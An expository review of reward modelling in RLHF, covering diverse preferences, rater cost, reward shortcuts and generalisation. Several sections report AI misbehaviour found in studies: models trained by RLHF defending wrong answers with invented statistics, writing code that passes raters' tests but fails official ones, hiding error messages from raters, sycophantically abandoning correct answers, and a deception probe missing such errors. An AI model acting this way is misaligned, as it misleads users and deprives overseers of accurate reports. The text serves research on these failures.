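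In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test a harder kind of generalisation, in which the best answer depends on the preference a user expresses. They had language models write four answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts, differing in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then rewrote the prompt so that this answer was the most suitable of the four. In one example, all four answers define armed robbery. The short, formal answer best suits a request for a precise legal definition, while the chatty one best suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

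The test has 1,097 sets of four answers, and each request comes in three wordings. Zhou and Li ran 24 reward models on it. The best model picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Model | Picks the better of two | Picks the best of four | Ranks answers identically for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, a language model asked to rank the answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
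| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |

The trained reward model chose nearly as well with about one-thirtieth as many parameters, and its rankings were much more stable. Size alone evidently does not solve the problem. Although the requests in this test contain the relevant context, the models chose a less suitable answer about half the time.

RMGAP has weaknesses as a measure of human preference. Language models wrote the requests and the answers, and the preferences concern style more than a user's background or needs. The researchers inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, but the benchmark treats an answer as correct because a language model wrote the request to fit it, and people might not always choose that answer.

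### Whether to keep a single score

The simplest response to these problems is to keep one score and give the reward model more context. The model scores a request and an answer together, so it can rank the plain ibuprofen answer first for a patient and the technical one first for a doctor if the request says who is asking. Developers can also make the standard explicit for raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. Writing down what each preference was about before labelling the pair made a language model's labels more accurate and helped avoid such conflicts.

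In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that first infers from the request how much weight to give goals such as safety and helpfulness, then uses those weights to score the answer. They report that it outperforms existing methods, but GPT-4 supplied the training labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles disagreement among people.

RMGAP is the best evidence against relying on context, because it shows that reward models often fail to use a preference even when the user states it. Users also leave out facts that matter. For example, a student who needs the Pell Grant may not mention their family's income. Those who favour a single score can reply that RMGAP tested existing models, not ones trained on many examples of the same request with different contexts. When a fact is missing, an assistant can ask for it, and raters can reward it for asking.

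Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead. In one version, the model gives every answer a mean and a standard deviation, which represents how much its value varies with hidden context. The predicted probability of a preference becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and withheld from the model which kind each one was. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without being told about it.

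The distribution can also guide the choice of answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead judged each answer by a pessimistic estimate, the value it would exceed in 99% of hidden contexts. This cut the rate to 20.3% with the bell-curve model and to 13.4% with a model that allows distributions of any shape. Both models were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model, which scored 68.2%. When answers were judged by their average scores, both models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one, so the gain came from using the pessimistic estimate.

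A developer could instead train one reward model for each group of raters, but someone would have to define the groups. With four equal groups, each model would also get only a quarter of the labels, which would double its expected error under the square-root rule unless the models share what they learn.

The main objection to both methods is that the assistant must still give one answer. A distribution shows that people disagree but doesn't settle whose preference should count, and a pessimistic rule may reject a controversial answer that a minority badly needs, such as advice about the Pell Grant. Defenders can reply that developers at least see the conflict and choose a rule for it, whereas a standard reward model applies the Borda count implicitly. The spread is also easier to estimate with several labels per pair, which most assistant datasets lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with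 Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets that have them, with about 8,000 to 40,000 examples each, and trains on the proportion of raters who chose each answer instead of only the winner.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms appropriate to its role rather than any individual's preferences. On this view, raters' choices are evidence about those norms, so a reward model that doesn't match some rater's taste is not necessarily wrong.

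This changes the question that raters should answer. A high-income user of the admissions chatbot may have no interest in the Pell Grant but still readily agree that a good admissions adviser would mention it to students who might qualify. If raters judge whether the advice is good instead of whether they would want it themselves, many labels could change even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

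People also disagree about norms. Some would want an assistant to volunteer a warning about a risky plan, and others would find that patronising. A developer who settles such questions in advance may impose one view on everyone and describe it as part of the role. Supporters of the approach can reply that people can challenge a written norm but not an average of anonymous labels. Stiennon's team reached near-unanimity after discussion, which suggests that giving reasons can resolve many disputes about quality, though a few colleagues with a shared goal will agree more easily than the users of a public assistant.

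## The cost and the errors of human judgement

People can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better, but whether a program gives wrong results does not depend on anyone's preference. Raters still need time to notice the fault, and developers pay for that time. If developers limit it, the labels may reflect how good an answer looks rather than how good it is.

### What a judgement costs

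In the 2017 robot experiments, a judgement took a few seconds and cost less than a cent. Judging written answers takes longer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to decide whether a language model's answers were correct. For an answer about a long passage, evaluators used the full three minutes allowed and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. For a short program, they took about nine minutes and earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

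The pay was designed to reward accuracy, so routine labelling may be cheaper. But each evaluator judged only one answer at a time, while a comparison requires reading two. At the other extreme, Wen and colleagues give one minute as an example of how long anonymous visitors spend on a vote at a site such as Chatbot Arena.

| Judgement | Time for each | Working years for one million |
|---|---|---|
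| Short robot clips | 3 to 5 seconds | About half a year |
| Casual vote between chatbots | About 1 minute | 8 |
| Answer about a long passage | 3 minutes | 25 |
| Helpfulness comparison (assumed time) | 5 minutes | 42 |
| Short program | About 9 minutes | 75 |
| Answer that needs research (assumed time) | 1 hour | 500 |

The five minutes for a helpfulness comparison is an assumption, chosen because it lies between the times for the passage and the program. At that rate, one million judgements take about 83,000 hours, or about 42 working years of 2,000 hours each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, raters would cost about $1.7 million. Specialists at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $8.3 million. Fifteen million comparisons, the number of pairs that WorldPM took from forum votes, would take 625 working years.

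In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) argues that even comparisons take too much deliberate effort to collect at scale. She suggests using more unsolicited feedback, such as demonstrations and discussions of good and bad behaviour.

### Wrong answers that look right

If raters skip certain checks, RLHF can reward a policy for making errors that only those checks would reveal. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

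For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on judgements of similar answers and arguments by people who had no time limit. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a simulated rater that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

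Real people then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers experienced in reading tasks and 10 students experienced in Python, and drew 250 questions for each task. The table shows how often the evaluators misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and training reward | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
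|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Training barely improved the answers' correctness but raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. When training used the reward model made for the reading task, evaluators' judgements were less accurate than random guessing.

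Evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors when judging the trained model. The programming result is the least certain statistically because it depends on only ten people.

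The trained reading model became better at defending wrong answers. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented statistics about the economic benefits. An evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which made them easier to reject.

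After training, the model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people much less often. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators judged single answers instead of comparing two, so the error rates may not apply to today's assistants.

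Errors like these also raise the cost of labelling, because each label carries less information. If an evaluator is equally likely to misjudge a right answer and a wrong one, the formula for the information in a label gives at most 0.10 bits for a judgement that is wrong 31.3% of the time, and at most 0.005 bits for one that is wrong 45.7% of the time. A developer would therefore need about 19 times as many judgements of the trained model's programs to get the same information.

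### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some raters never see everything that matters, unlike Wen's evaluators, who had the whole passage or program but ran out of time. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such ratings. It assumes that raters guess what happened from what they saw, then choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each behaviour's expected value under those guesses as its score. An ordinary reward model is fitted as if the raters had seen everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to them.

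In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, no attempt 0 and a failure with a visible error −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid an error and an 80% chance that it never tried.

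The rater therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2 points and prefers it to a visible error. If half of all installations succeed, the two ways of working compare as follows.

| | Average value as the rater sees it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Show error messages | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide error messages | 4.4 | 2.0 |

A policy trained on this rater's choices learns to hide errors, and collecting more labels only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their definition requires that raters overestimate the policy more than they would the best policy, and that it looks better to them than the best policy does. It doesn't require intent to deceive.

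A more suspicious rater would solve this problem. In the example, hiding errors no longer benefits the policy once the rater thinks an empty log conceals a failure more than five times out of six. But suspicion can also cause what the paper calls overjustification, where the policy gives up some real value to avoid being underestimated. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

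Lang and colleagues assume that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater. Under these assumptions, they prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could build those beliefs into the fitting formula. The paper tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of its software examples, all of which ordinary RLHF got wrong. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different rewards would have produced exactly the same choices, so the comparisons could not determine which was right.

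Real raters' beliefs are unknown and vary from person to person. When the comparisons determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, so an approximate model of the rater could still help. But the simulations were tiny, and the paper leaves open how to model raters in a complex setting.

### Agreeing with the user

Sometimes a rater has time to read both answers in full but prefers the less helpful one because it is more agreeable. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by supporting a mistaken opinion or praising poor work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake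 on 98% of questions.

To see whether comparisons reward this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A weighted sum of these features predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

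Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a point of reward-model score. The labels therefore rewarded agreement only modestly, along with other qualities. The users rated the answers in their own conversations, so an answer that agreed with the user often matched the rater's own beliefs.

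Raters can also favour a sycophantic answer even when they have no personal stake in it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, paired answers that convincingly supported it with answers that corrected it. Crowd workers who had not expressed the misconception judged the answers without being able to look anything up. They usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

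The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still scored higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions.

These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts. The results show how raters and reward models respond to a strong case for a false claim, but not how often an ordinary assistant would make one.

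Using such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to adjust its feedback to suit the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and were less influenced by users' opinions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

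### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings are the cheapest labels, because people give them for free while using a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

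OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said these ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

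A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer at the time. If an assistant encourages a user to quit their job, the user may rate the advice highly that evening and regret following it a month later, but the rating stays the same.

The checks before release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". Their instructions covered tone and style but did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway, after good results from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. A policy that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in such tests, because they measure approval.

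This explanation is OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to confirm it. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. Long-term satisfaction should be closer to what helps people, but it takes longer to measure, and users who never discover that an answer was wrong may remain satisfied.

### Sycophancy in later models

Assistants released since 2023 have continued to defer to users. SycEval, a 2025 Stanford University test using mathematical and medical questions, reported sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. That figure overstates the harm because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. In BrokenMath, which presents models with plausible but false mathematical claims, the best model tested was sycophantic in 29% of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones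 in both tests.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training to see where sycophancy arises. Models fresh from pretraining rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so at least some of the time. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones.

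That later training included imitation of written examples as well as learning from preferences, so comparisons are probably not the only cause. Yao and colleagues found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, which suggests that no single change to the labels would remove all sycophancy.

Much less is known about how sycophancy affects users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but concluded that researchers were not studying how people perceive it. One exception is a randomised study by María Victoria Carro (2024), in which sycophantic behaviour reduced people's trust in an assistant, even when they could check its answers. Users may therefore rate a flattering answer highly and still come to trust the assistant less.

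### Training raters and changing the question

Developers can try to improve the judgements themselves. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to choose in the way the fitting formula assumes. The usual assumption is that people comparing clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward, but they may prefer the one with the lower regret. Regret measures how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best possible ones.

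The two rules can rank the same clips differently. In the study's driving game, each move loses one point, a coin is worth one point and reaching the destination is worth 50. One clip could show a vehicle collecting three coins in three moves while driving away from the destination, and another could show it making three moves straight towards the destination without collecting any. The first clip has the higher total reward, 0 points to −3, but the second has the lower regret because the vehicle in the first now has to drive back.

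The researchers taught participants the game's true rewards, so they could calculate which choice each rule predicted. They then tried three ways of influencing people's choices:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's total reward or regret. This isn't possible in real use, where nobody knows the true reward in advance.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the total or the regret, and practised with feedback before they labelled 50 pairs. In a further experiment, they trained on the driving game and then labelled clips from a different game.
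- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage the total-reward rule, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage the regret rule.

| Method | Intended rule | Did choices move towards the rule? | Rewards learned from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Total reward | Yes | Better |
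| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, same game | Total reward | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, different game | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Training, different game | Regret | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Total reward | Slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | No significant change | Better |

The groups that saw the numbers had about 40 people each, but the others had nine or ten, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. When they added chance events to the driving game, neither new question moved choices significantly towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards the other rule.

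Changing a question takes little effort, so even a small improvement could be worthwhile. But these participants knew the true rewards and could see everything that happened. Learning to apply a rule more consistently would not have helped Wen's evaluators recognise an invented statistic. The difference between the rules also largely disappears when people compare single answers, as they usually do for assistants, so the study is more relevant to systems that carry out long sequences of actions.

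Clearer instructions can still help with single answers. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made raters more consistent in experiments by Dai and colleagues. But instructions leave room for interpretation, and raters have aims of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it particular norms.

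### More time, more raters and help with checking

Giving raters more time would probably catch more errors, but it is expensive. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. If three people spent 15 minutes each on every label, one million labels would take 375 working years.

Giving the original raters more time may not be enough to stop a policy from misleading people. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one of the two reward models learned from untimed judgements, yet the policy trained on it misled people about as much as the policy whose reward model learned from quick public votes. The first reward model may have imitated the careful judgements badly. Wen and colleagues did not test whether their evaluators would have caught more errors with more than three minutes.

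They also did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill. All of their programming evaluators had experience with Python, yet these evaluators accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Specialists should do better when the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, as it was for the crowd workers who judged misconceptions without being able to look anything up. They have less of an advantage when an answer is too long to check in the time allowed.

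Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people. This reduces errors when most raters are right, but increases them when most make the same mistake. If five people judged each wrong answer in Wen's reading task by majority vote, and each accepted wrong answers 41% of the time, as they did before RLHF, the majority would accept 33% of them. At the 65.1% rate after RLHF, the majority would accept 77%. This calculation treats the five judgements as independent and every answer as equally deceptive, but it shows how paying for five times as many labels could make the result worse.

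AI systems can also help people find flaws by writing tests for a program, criticising an answer, splitting a task into smaller parts or arguing opposite sides of a question. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help.

They tested one automatic detector, a probe that looks for signs of deception in a language model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Their probe did little better than guessing on programs from ordinary RLHF. A tool that catches deliberately planted errors may therefore miss the ones that a policy learns when it is trained to win raters' approval.

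## Whether a learned reward holds in new situations

A reward model can learn the wrong goal from careless or deceived raters, but it can also do so when every label is correct. This can happen if two rules pick the same answers in all or nearly all of the training comparisons, as accuracy and an authoritative tone did in an earlier example. The error appears when the model scores a pair on which the rules disagree, and an assistant that takes requests from the public will produce many such pairs.

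### How several rules fit the same comparisons

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and in every pair the more useful answer is also the longer one. Raters pick that answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model can produce this gap in many ways.

| Points for being more useful | Points for being longer | Predicted chance that a rater picks the useful answer when it is longer | Same chance when it is shorter |
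|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

All three reward models receive the same penalty on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs the developers collected in the same way.

Developers could add pairs in which the useful answer is shorter. A few may not be enough, though, because a network can measure length more easily than usefulness. Suppose the longer answer is more useful in 90% of pairs, and raters now always choose the more useful one. The network's own impression of which answer is more useful is right 80% of the time, whatever the lengths. The best-fitting points are then the logarithms of the odds that each clue is right:

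points for length = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2

points for apparent usefulness = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.4

When length and estimated usefulness favour different answers, the reward model picks the longer one. It is right on 90% of held-out pairs. In a new situation where the better answer is equally likely to be shorter or longer, its accuracy falls to 50%, although its estimate of usefulness alone would still have been right 80% of the time.

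The fitting worked correctly here, since relying on length is the best way to predict those comparisons. Developers could balance the pairs so that length no longer predicts the winner. Its fitted value would then fall to zero, and accuracy would be 80% in both situations. A more capable base model might also help, because its impression of usefulness would outweigh length if it were right more than 90% of the time. This may partly explain why the WorldPM models learned early that longer answers win and picked up the exceptions only slowly.

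### Shortcuts in robots and language models

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied reward models for simulated robots. The models made few errors on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on them performed badly. The problem got worse when the input included features that were merely correlated with good behaviour, when some labels were wrong, and when the reward model could not observe everything that mattered.

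For language models, the best-known shortcut is length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the improvement from RLHF in three settings came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gain in quality over the starting model.

The link between length and preference is fairly weak in the datasets researchers now use. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 56% in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. In three harmlessness datasets, the figure was between 34% and 43%, probably because a refusal tends to be shorter than the harmful answer it replaces. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from the helpfulness data would therefore do worse than guessing on the harmlessness data.

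### Searching for failures and training on them

Researchers can easily check whether a reward model relies on length as a shortcut, because they already suspect it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes using the reward model's own scores to guide a search for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

1. A policy trained to give harmless answers writes one, a token at a time. At each step, the program considers the five likeliest continuations and favours those that lower the reward model's score. The answer should still be harmless, but it scores badly.
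2. Another policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes harmful answers, and the program steers these towards high scores.
3. The researchers keep the answers that reverse the original ranking, pair them with the correct label, and retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together.

The search found strange failures. One reward model gave a badly misspelled answer about stealing personal data a score of 6.0, and the answer preferred in the original pair 3.4. A refusal with capital letters scattered through its words scored −1.2, while an answer describing ways to disrupt financial markets scored 2.1.

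Retraining used 10% more pairs. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy than the original ones when the researchers padded the preferred answers or repeated or misspelled harmful words in them, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the BeaverTails safety dataset. The researchers tested only 512 pairs from each dataset, so differences this small could be due to chance.

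The researchers also tried a version that takes less computation, training the finished BeaverTails reward model further on the discovered failures alone. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Corrections evidently have to be mixed with the original comparisons, or the reward model loses most of what it had learned.

This remedy may be harder to apply to helpfulness. A refusal with altered spelling is still a refusal, so the correct label is usually clear. But changing one word in a helpful answer about tax can make it wrong, so someone would have to check the altered answer. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest sending discovered failures to human raters, which would bring back some of the labelling work.

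### New wording and new subjects

Some developers do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they fit the policy itself to the comparisons, and the policy's probabilities then provide an implicit score for any answer:

implicit score = β × ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

where β is a fixed multiplier. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared such scores with those of separate reward models built from the same language models, with the same data and the same penalty.

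A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers h that tends to reflect meaning. If training leaves these representations fixed, one small training step on a comparison changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h(new answer) · [h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer)]

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with the preferred answer.

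The implicit score also depends on the exact words. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely at some point in an answer makes "certainly" less likely there. Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer.

To test this, researchers asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They trained separate reward models and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both types were perfect on the original wordings. When the researchers reworded all eight answers, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

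A policy can recognise good answers that it cannot write, so an inability to write them does not explain why implicit scores are worse. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit scores picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, although the same policy could not produce a single valid route.

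The results on ordinary preference data were less one-sided. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, general requests | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test with answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
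| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH, mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General requests and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A separate reward model handles new wording better, but after training on general requests it scored ten points lower on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for this gap to future work. New wording still affects separate reward models, which lost almost nine points when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish.

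In the last row, reward models that were nearly perfect on mathematics did no better than guessing on other requests. This seems to contradict WorldPM, in which votes on mathematics were as good as mixed votes at predicting preferences about everything else. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of training data reward different qualities. Forum readers vote for explanations that are clear and complete as well as correct, and those qualities matter in other subjects. The RewardMATH pairs may have let the models succeed with a much narrower rule. How far a reward generalises seems to depend more on which qualities the comparisons reward than on their subject.

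### From one helpfulness dataset to another

Even datasets described as measuring helpfulness differ a good deal. The average preferred answer has 56 tokens in Anthropic's data and 389 in HelpSteer3. People labelled both datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and tested each model on all three, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

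| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each column shows how much worse a reward model does when its training data come from a different source than the test. On Anthropic's test, the model trained on Anthropic's own data scored 22.6 points above guessing, while the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored 11.0 points above, about half as much. On UltraFeedback's test, the HelpSteer3 model's margin over guessing was more than four-fifths that of the model trained on UltraFeedback's own data.

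Using more labels from a different dataset did not make up for the mismatch. A small Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 74.0% on HelpSteer3 after training on about 8,900 of its pairs, while the large model trained on at least six times as many pairs from Anthropic's data reached 67.8%.

Part of the loss comes from the projects giving their raters different instructions, rather than from a failure to generalise. A reward model that perfectly captured what one group wanted would still mispredict some of the other group's choices. Le and colleagues acknowledge that requests, answers and labelling rules all changed at once, and that their experiment cannot separate the effects.

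The experiments mainly tested what happens when a supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model to learn from. This imitates a future in which people have to judge systems more capable than themselves. The experiments covered helpfulness and harmlessness in two families of models.

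Within a single dataset, large models trained on a weak supervisor's labels were on average 1.0 point less accurate than large models trained on the original labels. On other datasets, they were 6.4 points less accurate than models trained directly on those datasets. Models trained on the first dataset's original labels would still have been 5.2 points less accurate, so most of the gap came from the change of dataset and only about 1.2 points from the weak supervisor.

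The study's proposed remedy, called ANCHOR, addresses the smaller part. It adds a penalty during training for moving the network's internal representations away from those of the original language model:

total penalty = penalty on comparisons + λ × average squared distance from the original representations

The idea is that pretraining has already produced representations that work across many situations, and that fitting to one dataset distorts them. With λ set to 0.0001, the part of the gap due to weak labels shrank from 1.2 points to 0.2, but the 5.2 points due to the change of dataset remained. A typical training run took about 14% longer.

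The method also failed in one case. A large Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's data, below the 59.4% of the small model that supervised it. Training the large model on the original labels instead raised its score only to 58.4%, so better supervision would not have closed the gap.

### Robots whose rewards rise as they fail

A new physical task changes what counts as success, and video does not always show the difference. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models that score videos of robots. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model's scores ranked the two in the same order as the human evaluator's scores from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories run robot policies on real hardware.

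| Task | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 72% to 77% |
| Turning an object round, or pouring | Low to middle 60s |
| Using a tool | 52% to 62% |

Guessing would again give 50%. In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three reward models gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while two of the models gave increasing rewards.

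The training of one of these models, ReWind, suggests why. For a successful video with T frames, the training target at frame t is t/T, so the reward should climb steadily from near 0 to 1. In such videos, progress on the task and elapsed time lead to the same prediction, just as usefulness and length did in the earlier example. ReWind also trains on artificial failures with a target of zero, made by shuffling or altering successful videos, but a shuffled video doesn't look much like a real failure, such as a robot knocking over a bowl.

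Adding up the rewards for every frame also penalises a late failure too little. If the reward climbs steadily over 100 frames and the robot drops its tool at frame 90, giving zero reward from that frame on lowers the total by only about a fifth. Any long task scored this way would have the same problem, including office work by a software agent, where one mistaken email near the end can undo everything before it.

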